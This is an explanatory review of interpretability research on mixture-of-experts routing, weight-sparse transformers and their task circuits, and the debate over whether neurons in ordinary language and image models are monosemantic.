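Herbst and colleagues also argue that whole experts have coherent roles. For each expert, they collected the 20 passages in which it changed the residual stream most, and a language model summarized them in a one-sentence label. Predicting from these labels whether an expert was active in a passage usually gave F1 scores above 0.8. One OLMoE expert closes LaTeX brackets, and one in Qwen3 responds to the administrative geography of Iran.

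Such narrow labels can't describe everything an expert does. OLMoE uses 8 of its 64 experts on each token, so an average expert processes 12.5% of all tokens. The average in the Qwen3 model is about 6%. LaTeX brackets and Iranian districts are far rarer than that, so most of the tokens these experts process must be something else, unless the router uses them much less than average. The labels describe where the experts have their largest effects.

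To test the labels, Herbst and colleagues wrote new prompts for 30 OLMoE experts. The router consistently chose each expert on prompts that matched its label, which supports the labels. On prompts written for other experts, it left the expert out 80% of the time, less than the 87.5% expected for a randomly chosen expert. These prompts therefore don't show that the experts are inactive outside their labelled roles.

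In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) reached a different conclusion by studying what makes the router choose an expert. They used sparse autoencoders to find the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose each expert, then grouped similar features into about 50 clusters. An expert's 20 features fell into an average of 10.8 clusters in OLMoE and 11.3 in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, compared with about 16.6 for random features. Experts are therefore more coherent than random collections of features, but most seem to handle several subjects. The number of subjects depends on how finely one divides the clusters, since anatomy and diseases could count as two subjects or as one medical domain.

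Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons for this mixing. First, unrelated subjects rarely occur together, so an expert can handle both with little interference, much as a neuron can. Second, the load-balancing penalty may contribute, because it pushes the router to spread each subject over many experts when a training batch contains only a few subjects. The second reason seems less convincing for OLMoE, whose batches of four million tokens probably cover many subjects.

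Ye and colleagues accept that single experts are polysemantic but argue that paths through several layers are monosemantic. They recorded the top expert for each token in nine consecutive layers of gpt-oss-20b and grouped tokens that followed the same path. One group contained "overseas" and Chinese words with the same meaning. With 32 experts per layer, there are about 35 trillion possible paths, so a path can be very specific even if every expert on it handles many subjects. Such a path resembles a feature spread over several polysemantic neurons.

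To find out what the paths reflect, Ye and colleagues split the residual stream into the part that affects the router's scores and the part that doesn't, then clustered tokens by each part separately. At least 95% of the groups were interpretable in both cases, so interpretability alone doesn't distinguish routing from other ways of sorting tokens. However, in a sample of ten tokens, groups based on the part that affects routing contained an average of 4.3 different tokens, compared with 1.1 for the other part. Routing therefore seems to reflect a token's function more than its exact text. The chosen expert still receives both parts, so a clear routing decision doesn't guarantee that the computation inside the expert is as clear.

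If each expert is a single neuron, the router chooses neurons directly. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, built such layers and removed the neurons' nonlinear function, so each neuron's contribution is

*g*ᵢ(**u**ᵢ·**x**)**v**ᵢ

where **u**ᵢ holds its incoming weights and **v**ᵢ its outgoing ones. Each group of neurons uses eight at a time. These models predicted text competitively with dense models and other mixtures for the same amount of training computation, and adding a ReLU made them worse. Without the gate, almost every input would activate almost every neuron, so the selectivity comes from the gate. Schug examined sets of active neurons rather than single ones. In a small model trained on children's stories, the set for "dog" resembled the sets for other animals.

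Even very small experts can therefore share meanings through combinations. *Interpretable by Construction*, a progress report on models based on PEER and Monet, describes one meaning per expert as a goal not yet reached. A commenter warned that one expert could mean "dog" when active alone, another could mean "cat", and the two together could mean "bird". The author proposed checking whether pairs of experts are active together more often than chance predicts. This check would flag suspicious pairs, but it could also flag monosemantic experts for "bird" and "feathers", which would often be active together, so one would also need to check whether the text that activates both experts fits both of their individual descriptions.

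## Transformers trained with almost all weights set to zero

Setting most weights to zero limits which parts of a network are connected, whereas mixtures of experts limit which parts run on a given token. Sharing neurons between features saves neurons but not necessarily connections, so a network with many neurons and few connections gains less from mixing features. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models in which as few as one weight in a thousand was nonzero. These models had much smaller circuits than ordinary models, but some units still had several meanings, and it is disputed whether the circuits show how the models really work.

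### Penalizing long connections

An earlier method applied a similar idea to much smaller networks. In an ordinary network, swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with their weights, changes neither the output nor the usual penalties. Nothing therefore encourages neurons that work together to form a separate group. In a brain, by contrast, long connections cost energy and space. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, imitated this cost by giving every neuron a position in space and minimizing

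prediction loss + λ Σ *d*|*w*|

where the sum covers all connections, *w* is a connection's weight and *d* is the distance between the two neurons. If all distances were equal, this would be an ordinary L1 penalty on the weights. Gradual training can get stuck with a few long connections, so the method, called Brain-Inspired Modular Training, also swaps neurons from time to time if that shortens the connections.

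Some of the resulting networks were simple enough to understand from a drawing. One was trained to compute *x*₁², *x*₁² + *x*₂² and *x*₁² + *x*₂² + *x*₃². In one of its hidden layers, only three neurons stayed active, one for each square. Another learned to combine rearrangements of four objects, and one of its units showed whether a rearrangement was even or odd.

Separate modules did not always have separate functions. A network that added numbers modulo 59 formed three modules, but removing any one of them reduced its accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. The penalty also lowered accuracy on handwritten digits slightly, from 98.5% to 98.0%, and raised errors on two of the three formula tasks about eightfold and elevenfold, though these errors remained small.

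These tasks are a much easier test than language. They involve few features, so the networks had spare neurons and little need to mix features.

### Keeping one weight in a thousand

Gao and colleagues trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They began by keeping all the weights and gradually kept fewer, usually over the first half of training. Because they still computed updates for the zeroed weights, a deleted connection could return if a later update made it large enough. In the random patterns of connections that Jermyn and colleagues tried in toy networks, missing connections could not return.

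In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero, including the weights that turn tokens into vectors. The models also kept only the strongest quarter of the activations wherever a layer reads from the residual stream, computes something or writes a result. A table that adjusts the prediction based only on the current token stayed dense, so the sparse weights didn't have to store which tokens often follow each other.

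When a transformer can have only a limited number of nonzero weights, spreading a concept over many units uses up more of them. Suppose ten neurons use the same concept. They need ten weights to read it if it has its own residual channel, meaning one axis of the residual stream, but fifty if it is spread over five channels.

The limit on nonzero weights also affects parts of the network that constraints on MLP neurons don't. Rotating the residual stream would make sparse weight matrices dense, so the stream's axes become a privileged basis, as do the channels inside attention heads. Gao and colleagues also replaced LayerNorm with RMSNorm, which rescales a vector without subtracting its mean, so that zeros stay zero. RMSNorm can still amplify faint signals.

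A transformer with almost all weights set to zero can still have polysemantic neurons. Merging two neurons with three connections each produces one neuron with six, so the total number of weights stays the same. But if the model has plenty of neurons, merging them has no advantage, and correcting the resulting interference may take extra weights.

### Smaller circuits for 20 coding tasks

To test whether the models were easier to understand, the researchers wrote 20 tasks in which a model chooses between two next tokens. In one, it has to predict whether a string ends with a single or a double quotation mark. In another, it has to track whether a variable contains a set or a string to predict whether ".add" or "+=" comes next.

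The researchers then searched for the smallest circuit that could do each task. A circuit consists of nodes and the nonzero weights between them, called edges. A node can be a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a residual channel that a layer reads from or writes to. The search gave every node a switch that, when off, froze the node's activation at its average over the training data, which is called mean ablation. An optimizer adjusted the switches to reduce both the task loss and the number of nodes left on. The target loss was 0.15, equivalent to giving the correct token a probability of about 86%.

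Circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model with the same loss on the training data. They were necessary for the tasks, because ablating only the circuit severely reduced performance. Reducing the number of nonzero weights made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both.

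The 16-fold difference is hard to interpret because it counts edges. Any group of nodes in a sparse model has few edges between them, so a circuit can have far fewer edges without having fewer nodes. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) found this in image-recognition transformers whose weights were removed after training. With 70% of the weights removed, the circuits for recognizing a class of images contained about a third as many weights as before, and with 90% removed, about a ninth. But the circuits contained slightly more nodes, 15.8% of the total compared with 15.0% in the original model. The neurons also did not become more specific to one class.

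Zhang suggests that a network trained with sparse weights can organize its computation around the missing connections, while pruning a finished network only removes connections from a computation that is already there. This is plausible, but Zhang did not test it directly by training the same image model with sparse weights from the start.

Sparse activations can also produce small circuits. In the model of Korznikov and colleagues, a median of 12 MLP neurons was enough to reproduce a single prediction. But each of these circuits explains only one prompt, while those of Gao and colleagues have to work for a whole task.

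### How one model closes a string

The clearest circuit, for quotation marks, has 12 nodes and 9 edges. To close the string in `print("hello`, the model has to detect that the string began with a double quotation mark.

The first MLP layer uses two neurons to turn the opening token into two signals. One is positive for both kinds of quotation mark, so it shows where a string begins. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it shows which kind opened the string.

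A later attention head uses the first signal as its key, which determines how strongly the head attends to each token, and the second as its value, the information it copies. The head therefore ignores "hello", attends to the opening mark and copies its type to the last token. The model predicts a double quotation mark if the copied number is positive and a single one if it is negative.

The two neurons and the two attention channels in this circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. That is few enough that someone might be able to find the mechanism by following connections, without knowing the task in advance. These components may also do something else through the other 32 edges.

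A second circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens and checks whether the average is above a threshold. If this account is right, the model should make mistakes on very long lists, because the extra tokens dilute the average. The full model did fail on long nested lists, and dense models of similar ability failed in the same way. This correct prediction is better evidence for the account than the circuit's small size.

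Gao and colleagues interpreted only three circuits in detail, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. Even the simplified bracket circuit uses channels with 283 edges to the rest of the network, and components left out of the description have another 1,217. The third circuit, which tracks a variable's type, is only partly understood.

### Nodes that stay mixed

A node can have a clear meaning in one task and other meanings elsewhere, so the researchers also looked at what nodes do across all the training data. Some had a single meaning there too. One attention channel in the quotation-mark circuit was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero everywhere else. The researchers chose this example because it was unusually clean, and say other nodes are less monosemantic. They describe randomly chosen nodes as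 somewhat interpretable.

The more complex tasks involved more mixing. Concepts were often spread over several nodes that also had other functions, though much less than in dense models. The researchers give two possible explanations. The first is that a little superposition within small groups of nodes may benefit a model, in which case some mixing would remain in any model trained to predict well. The second is that the models may still be too narrow, since they have thousands of units per layer, while large sparse autoencoders have millions.

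If the second explanation is right, mixing should disappear as models get wider. Wider models did have smaller circuits, but the paper doesn't report how the share of mixed nodes changes with width. Testing this would also take a lot of compute, because making both the MLP layers and the residual stream a thousand times wider would multiply the number of possible connections by a million, even if the number of nonzero connections stayed fixed.

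Part of the mixing may come from the training method. The researchers usually kept at least four nonzero weights on each neuron to prevent neurons from becoming permanently inactive. They suspect that this keeps some useless neurons active and makes randomly chosen nodes look less monosemantic.

Simplifying a circuit can also hide mixing. In the bracket circuit, two attention layers write nearly the same signal to one residual channel. The researchers removed the second layer's contribution and scaled up the first to compensate, which would have hidden any other information the second signal carried. To check, they replaced the second signal with a scaled copy of the first across the training data. This raised the loss by 0.0007, compared with 0.004 when they set the second signal to zero, so most of that signal's effect was redundant.

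Some nodes have one meaning but aren't simply on or off. The node for nesting depth has different strengths outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list. Such a node is monosemantic in a reasonable sense, but understanding it requires explaining its strength as well as when it is active.

These results are more encouraging than those for methods that constrain only MLP neurons, because the limit on weights covers the whole transformer and leaves fewer places for mixing to move. But nobody has measured the total amount of mixing in a weight-sparse model and a dense one of equal performance, so the apparent reduction is only an impression based on a few circuits.

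### Do the circuits show what the full model does?

A small circuit that solves a task is informative only if the full model solves the task in the same way. In 2026, a researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme tested this by repeating the experiments with models trained on simple stories. There were three tasks:

- choosing "he" or "she" to match a name
- choosing "him" or "her" to refer to the first of two people in a sentence
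- deciding whether a sentence ends in a period or a question mark

On the two pronoun tasks, sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense model with the same task loss. The replication counted nodes, so the difference wasn't just due to sparse models having fewer edges. On the third task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

The researcher then tried a nonsense version of the first task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The model had no reason to learn this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time. Pruning must have combined parts that normally do something else. The real task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss. This difference is somewhat reassuring, but 30 nodes is still a small circuit.

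Individual nodes also changed roles after pruning. One node was positive for male names in the full model but negative for female names in the pruned model. Another distinguished questions from statements only in the pruned model. An attention head that attended strongly back to the name in the full model attended to all tokens equally after pruning. The pruned circuit still worked because it kept only value channels that are close to zero on every token except names.

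The clearest failure was on the task with two people. The sentences used for pruning always had one man and one woman, so a circuit could find the right pronoun by using the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. The full model was right 89% of the time on such sentences and 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it can't have relied mainly on the opposite of the second person's gender. The researcher ran the pruning 100 times, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of those circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability close to zero when both people had the same gender. They apparently did choose the opposite of the second person's gender, even though the full model didn't rely mainly on that method.

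LayerNorm contributed to the problem. Switching off most nodes makes the activations smaller, and LayerNorm scales them back up. A few nodes that each contribute a little to the right answer can then seem sufficient, even if the full model relies on many more. When the researcher fixed the LayerNorm scales at their values in the full model, the circuits became much larger. These circuits also did better on the same-gender sentences in the bigger of two models but worse in the smaller one, so fixing the scales is not a complete solution.

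Zhang found that this effect can also distort comparisons between dense and sparse models. Circuits in the image models agreed less with their full models when LayerNorm could amplify the remaining activations. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the dense model's score fell from 0.78 to 0.63, while the score for models with 90% of their weights removed fell only from 0.74 to about 0.70. The dense model therefore needs more nodes to reach the same agreement unless the amplification is corrected. RMSNorm also rescales activations, so this effect could explain part of the 16-fold difference that Gao and colleagues found.

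Some of the replication's failures may not apply to the original circuits. The replication set deleted nodes to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits than setting them to their averages. Its author later thought that averages might have been more faithful, though with circuits of about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name. The correct prediction about long lists also supports the bracket circuit.

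But Gao and colleagues broadly agree with the criticism. They say that mean ablation is an imperfect test and that their circuits don't fully pass a stricter one, in which the deleted nodes take the values they have on other, randomly chosen inputs. They also argue that mean ablation is unlikely to make a model look more interpretable than it is, but the nonsense task is a reason to doubt that.

According to the replication, these results count against the pruning method, not against training with sparse weights. A weight-sparse model could be easier to understand even if this way of finding circuits is unreliable. The next step would be to find circuits with a more faithful method and check whether sparse models still have smaller ones. One suggestion in the discussion of the replication was to ablate many different subsets of the supposedly irrelevant nodes instead of always ablating all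 of them, because errors can cancel out when all the nodes are ablated together.

### Explaining single weights

Studying what a single weight does across all the training data avoids the problem of choosing a circuit. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'".

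To test a rule, the researchers restored the removed weight only where the rule applied, then only where it did not. Suppose removing the weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it where the rule applies leaves the loss 0.0002 above normal, the rule recovers 80% of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else leaves the loss 0.0009 above normal, that recovers only 10%. The score is the smaller of 80% and 100% − 10%, which is 80%. A weight counted as interpretable if its best rule scored at least 75% and applied to no more than half of all tokens. The second condition excludes rules that score well because they apply almost everywhere.

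The table shows the share of nonzero MLP weights that passed. The strictest test used ten new samples of text and required a weight's average score to be reliably high.

| Model | Text used to write the rules | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, from the replication | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, from the replication | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
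| Dense, Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Sparse models did better on every test, and the relative difference was largest on the strictest one. The absolute figures are less certain. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a conference version of the work, reports rates of 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which correspond to the test with one new sample. Using a different language model to write the rules changed some rates by up to 30 percentage points, but the four models stayed in the same order.

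A typical weight in a dense model also has less effect on its own, which makes its role harder to measure. This probably explains part of the gap but not all, because the sparse models still did better when Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim compared weights with effects of similar size. About a quarter of the sparse models' most influential weights passed the strictest test.

Most weights in the sparse models still failed. Some of them may have a clear role that the rules could not express, because a rule could refer only to tokens within a short window. For one weight in the quotation-mark circuit, the best score rose from −0.98 when rules could use only the current token to 0.83 when they could also use up to eight earlier tokens, which make it possible to tell whether a quotation mark opens or closes a string. The rules also could not refer to meaning, such as whether a phrase describes a person.

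A neuron can be polysemantic even when each of its weights is interpretable. If a neuron responds to both cats and cars, for example, one incoming weight might matter only for cats and another only for cars. A neuron with a single meaning can also have weights with narrower meanings. One neuron in the model of Gao and colleagues responds to numbers, and its nine incoming weights include separate ones for numbers with one, two and three digits.

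A neuron in the replication's sparse model seems to detect verbs of speech, such as "whispered" and "announced". Of its 86 nonzero incoming weights, only 20 had effects large enough to study. Some raised the activation on verbs of speech, while others lowered it on verbs such as "thought" and "believed", on "would" and "could", or around punctuation. These weights help explain how the neuron becomes selective, which its activations alone don't show. But the rules describe only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the computation.

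### Compute costs and ways around them

Weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability, partly because zeros still take up space in the weight matrices. If 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a model with 10 million nonzero weights has matrices with 10 billion entries. Skipping the zeros is difficult because graphics processors are built to multiply large, dense blocks of numbers. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on dense blocks, but only about 60 trillion on its more flexible circuits. Training also produces many inactive neurons and needs dense updates to decide which connections to keep.

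Gao and colleagues struggled to keep larger models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still described this as an open problem. The researchers don't expect to ever train the most capable models this way. They hope to build interpretable models up to about the level of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and to look for the same mechanisms in dense models. They also suggest combining sparse weights with a mixture of experts.

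A sparse model can also be trained as a readable counterpart to an existing dense one. In the experiments that did this, small networks called bridges translated between the two models' activations before every attention and MLP layer. Besides predicting text, the sparse model and the bridges learned to match the dense model's activations and to work in hybrids, where one model computes the early layers and the other computes the rest.

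In one test, the researchers found the channel in a four-layer sparse model that represents the type of quotation mark. They changed it from double to single and used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model then became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A second test, which changed whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These two hand-picked examples show that a readable channel can correspond to a direction that affects the dense model, but not that both models use the same circuit. The dense model's own neurons stay as mixed as before. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes two ways forward: extracting circuits from dense models and more efficient training.

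*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) later took up the idea of starting with a dense model. It approximates a model's weight matrix *W* by the product of two sparse matrices, *A* and *B*. The units between *A* and *B* each read from a few inputs and write to a few outputs, so they can serve as the nodes of a circuit. The method needed less than 1% of the data that competing methods needed to replace the matrix equally well, and the resulting circuits usually had fewer edges. In a model with 27 billion parameters, the researchers replaced only one matrix. They replaced all the attention and MLP matrices at once only in GPT-2 Small. The method adds new units to describe a computation that the model learned with dense weights, so it can't show whether training with sparse weights would have prevented mixing.

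Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, continued training existing models with a gate between every pair of tokens in each attention head. They reduced the number of open gates for as long as the prediction loss stayed near a target. A model with 7 billion parameters kept 0.44% of its connections between tokens, while its loss rose from 2.24 to 2.29. Circuits for specific tasks needed up to four times fewer attention heads and up to 100 times fewer edges. This model is far larger than any weight-sparse model so far, but the method removes connections between tokens, not between neurons. Sparse attention makes it easier to see where a model gets its information, but the weights of each head and neuron remain dense and can still mix features.

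## How monosemantic neurons are in networks trained the ordinary way

Several researchers argued in 2026 that neurons in ordinary networks are already mostly monosemantic. If they are right, the extra computation that weight-sparse models need would be hard to justify.

Evidence from 2023 suggested that few neurons were interpretable. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Cammarata, who started an automated project at OpenAI that year, recalls that only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure. In October 2026 Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, gave a very different estimate for Qwen3-32B, an open language model. This estimate counted the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation, called poles, separately. Roughly 90% of poles had one main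 function, often with small offshoots, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Results were similar for models with up to trillions of parameters.

These estimates differ in their models, tools and standards. Bricken and colleagues rated the neurons of a tiny model over their whole range of activations, whereas Cammarata's estimate treats positive and negative activations separately and accepts offshoots. Measuring how much of the difference comes from the networks themselves would require rating old and new models by the same rules. Cammarata came close to doing this for one image model.

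### InceptionV1 with a better architecture

When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they found almost none of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. Cammarata trained new versions with architectural improvements that others had since developed to help deep layers learn, keeping the size of the model and the training data the same. In these versions, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret, and the earlier layers were broadly readable too. Cammarata also retrained the original architecture and its deep layers were still messy, so better interpretability tools can't explain the whole improvement.

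This result is better evidence about whether polysemanticity is necessary than the estimate for Qwen3-32B, because it compares two ways of training a network of the same size. If the last layer had mixed features only because it had too few neurons, better architecture alone should not have separated them. Whether a neuron is "easily interpretable" is still a judgement, and the neurons could have further meanings when weakly active. But small differences in judgement can't explain such a large improvement.

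Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Under the theory of superposition, a smaller network should put more unrelated features on the same neuron, provided the features are rare enough. Cammarata instead found that neurons in smaller networks represented broader concepts. A small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for specific kinds. In toy-model terms, the small network lost some distinctions rather than storing them in overlapping directions. The small versions are the more demanding test because the original InceptionV1 has 1,024 neurons in its last layer and only about 1,000 image classes to recognize, so it was hardly short of neurons there.

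Two well-known examples of mixing in the original network also look weaker now. One is a circuit Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread over a set of dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. If so, there is little reason to think the network stored the car feature there. Cammarata also knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

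The other example is the neuron for cats and cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. Olah and colleagues had argued from their generated images that it was not responding to a shared trait. Researchers could settle this by showing the neuron plain V shapes and V shapes in other objects, much as the curve detectors were tested with drawn curves. If it responds to all of them, it has one meaning. If it responds only to cats and cars, the V shape may explain how they came to share a neuron, but someone reading the network would still have to work out which of the two was present.

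Faults in the late layers also can't directly explain mixing in the early ones, where *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* found polysemantic neurons that sparse autoencoders could split into cleaner features. The split alone doesn't show that the parts were unrelated, since an autoencoder can also divide a coherent neuron into special cases. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an image network from 2012, explanations based on neurons were less complete and less interpretable than explanations based on principal components, the directions in which activations vary most. This shows that neurons aren't always a good basis, but AlexNet is older than InceptionV1, so later architectures could still have cleaner neurons.

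### How one meaning grows into several

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity to recursive generalization, in which a neuron acquires new meanings that develop from one it already has. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the neuron's final behavior could easily conclude that it combined a spelling pattern with an unrelated phrase.

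Under recursive generalization, each new meaning of a neuron resembles an earlier one, so a researcher who knows one meaning has some idea where to look for the others. Superposition would produce a different pattern, because almost any two rare features can share a neuron with little interference, whether or not their meanings are related.

A chain of small steps can connect almost any two things. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that also has a rare role involving tornadoes. The words "Colorado" and "tornado" end in the same three letters, and Colorado has tornadoes. Someone looking for a connection can therefore find two, but neither shows that the network learned one role from the other.

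Checkpoints saved during training give better evidence, and could also reveal chance overlaps. If a neuron first responds to one thing and then spreads to similar things, that supports recursive generalization. Cammarata has watched neurons grow during training and reports seeing this branching pattern everywhere, including in the least readable neurons of the retrained original InceptionV1. Another check would be to pair meanings from different neurons at random and ask raters whether they are related. If raters find connections in most random pairs, finding them within neurons means little.

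Even when a neuron's development is well documented, the trained neuron isn't necessarily monosemantic in the strict sense. For example, a strong weight from the "iy" neuron could still relate to either the letters or home repairs.

### Counting the positive and negative sides separately

The neurons of many current language models can have large negative activations, unlike ReLU neurons. Each computes two weighted sums of its input, a gate *g* and a second sum *u*, and its activation is

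*a* = SiLU(*g*) · *u*

where SiLU(*g*) is *g* times the sigmoid of *g*. This is close to *g* when *g* is large and positive, and close to zero when *g* is large and negative. With *g* = 3, the activation is about 5.7 if *u* is 2 and −5.7 if *u* is −2. With *g* = −3 and *u* = 2, it is only −0.3. The gate mostly determines whether the neuron is active, and *u* determines the sign.

A neuron can therefore respond to one feature with positive activations and to an unrelated one with negative activations. Such a neuron is polysemantic by the usual definition, but Cammarata's method would not detect this, because it would count two poles that each respond to one feature. This arrangement, with two features in opposite directions along one dimension, was also the most common one in the toy models of superposition.

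The count is still useful, because a researcher can tell from the sign which of the two features is present. That makes the neuron much easier to read than one that responds to both with the same sign. But the 90% is a share of poles, and if the two poles of each neuron were independent, both would have one main job in only 81% of neurons. In some of those, the two jobs would be unrelated.

### How much the weak activations matter

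Almost every estimate depends on how far below a neuron's strongest activations the observer looks. Cammarata says that weaker activations mostly add related meanings. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him. In small samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when judged by their strong activations. That figure matches the 90% of poles with one main job plus the 7% with two related ones. Counting related jobs as one therefore raises the estimate for Qwen3-32B by about seven percentage points, and counting every weaker, related meaning separately could lower it by much more.

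Whether a neuron looks monosemantic also depends on which activations count as "strong". One can keep activations above some fraction of the neuron's maximum, or keep a fixed percentage of the highest ones. Suppose a neuron reaches 10 on one token in a million, always for one concept, and 4 on one token in a thousand, always for another. Keeping everything above half the maximum leaves only the first concept. Keeping the top 0.1% leaves almost only the second, which accounts for 999 of every 1,000 remaining tokens. The neuron could be called monosemantic under either definition, but for different concepts.

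Tigges and colleagues, who also work at Goodfire, avoided part of this problem by testing which activations affect the model's loss. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, they kept only the 320 strongest activations among the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts for each token, and the loss rose by just 2.9%. This makes it unlikely that most of the model's ability depends on features hidden in weak activations, as some of the ability of models with softmax linear units may.

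A 2.9% rise in loss is modest but not negligible. If the original loss was about 2, the rise is nearly 0.06. Heimersheim estimated that a rise of 0.05 in GPT-2 Small was like losing about a fifth of the model's parameters. The comparison is rough because the models are so different, but the weak activations clearly affect the model's predictions.

The result also depends on which neurons one counts. The model has a shared expert that runs on every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. inneratom-ai calculated that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, including the shared expert. Ranking all the active neurons together reduced the share needed to 12% for the same rise in loss.

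inneratom-ai then measured 23 open models and allowed each the same 2.9% rise. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number of neurons per token rose in all four families of dense models, which don't use experts:

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
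|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Dense models therefore rely on far more of their neurons than the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept. Herbst and colleagues also found expert neurons less polysemantic than dense ones, especially with sparser routing, although their method favoured mixture models. Results from one mixture model are a poor guide to dense models. The table also doesn't show how many meanings each neuron has, since a model could use 286,000 monosemantic neurons on a token or a few hundred polysemantic ones.

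Tigges and colleagues found that most of a neuron's influence on later computation comes from activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. These extremes make up about 6% of the neuron's activations. Many features are much rarer than that, so the extremes can include several unrelated topics.

### Descriptions that predict what a neuron does

To find out whether the influential range has one meaning, Tigges and colleagues sorted each neuron's activations into modes, which are groups of activations with similar causes and effects elsewhere in the network. Most neurons had either one mode or one that was far more important than the rest, and the other neurons had a few modes. The researchers say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

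They then had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write short descriptions of them. A second model used the descriptions in several tests. It could distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This result is encouraging, but the test isn't very demanding, because random text rarely has anything to do with a given neuron. A description with two meanings, such as "Colorado or tornadoes", could pass as easily as a description with one.

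A harder test was to simulate the neuron. The researchers ablated it, which made the model's predictions worse, and then supplied the activations that the second model had predicted from the description. For strong activations, this recovered 73% of the repairable damage. A description that captured only the examples that activate a neuron most would do worse, because the simulation has to get the strength right on each token. The remaining 27% could come from meanings missing from the description or from errors in predicting activation strength for the meanings in it.

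Text written from the descriptions also activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This shows that a description identifies something that strongly activates the neuron, but it can't rule out that other things do too.

These tests measure something slightly different from monosemanticity, because a neuron with three unrelated modes can have an accurate description that lists all three. That description may be enough to predict the neuron's behaviour, but someone trying to read a circuit from its weights would still have several possible interpretations of each connection.

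### What a neuron adds to the output

Shone and Dunlap judged neurons by their outputs and found two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This is far less mixing than studies of inputs had suggested.

The structure of an MLP layer makes outputs simpler than inputs. As Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, explain, a neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation:

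contribution = *a***w**

Thousands of different inputs can activate a neuron, but they can change only the size and sign of its contribution, which is always a multiple of a fixed vector **w**. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the gate of the neuron that promotes "John" is open only when the neuron's activation is negative, so the neuron always adds some amount of −**w**, which makes "John" more likely. It promotes "John" for both the Gospel author and John the Ripper, so a researcher who sees only that the neuron fires can't tell whether the text is about scripture or hacking.

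Which view is better depends on the purpose. The output is the natural place to look when explaining why the model wrote "John", but detecting that a model is processing a dangerous request requires knowing what activates the neuron. Shone and Dunlap found that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Unrelated inputs that activate the same neuron would cause false alarms, which could explain why the neurons did worse than the classifiers, though other weaknesses could too.

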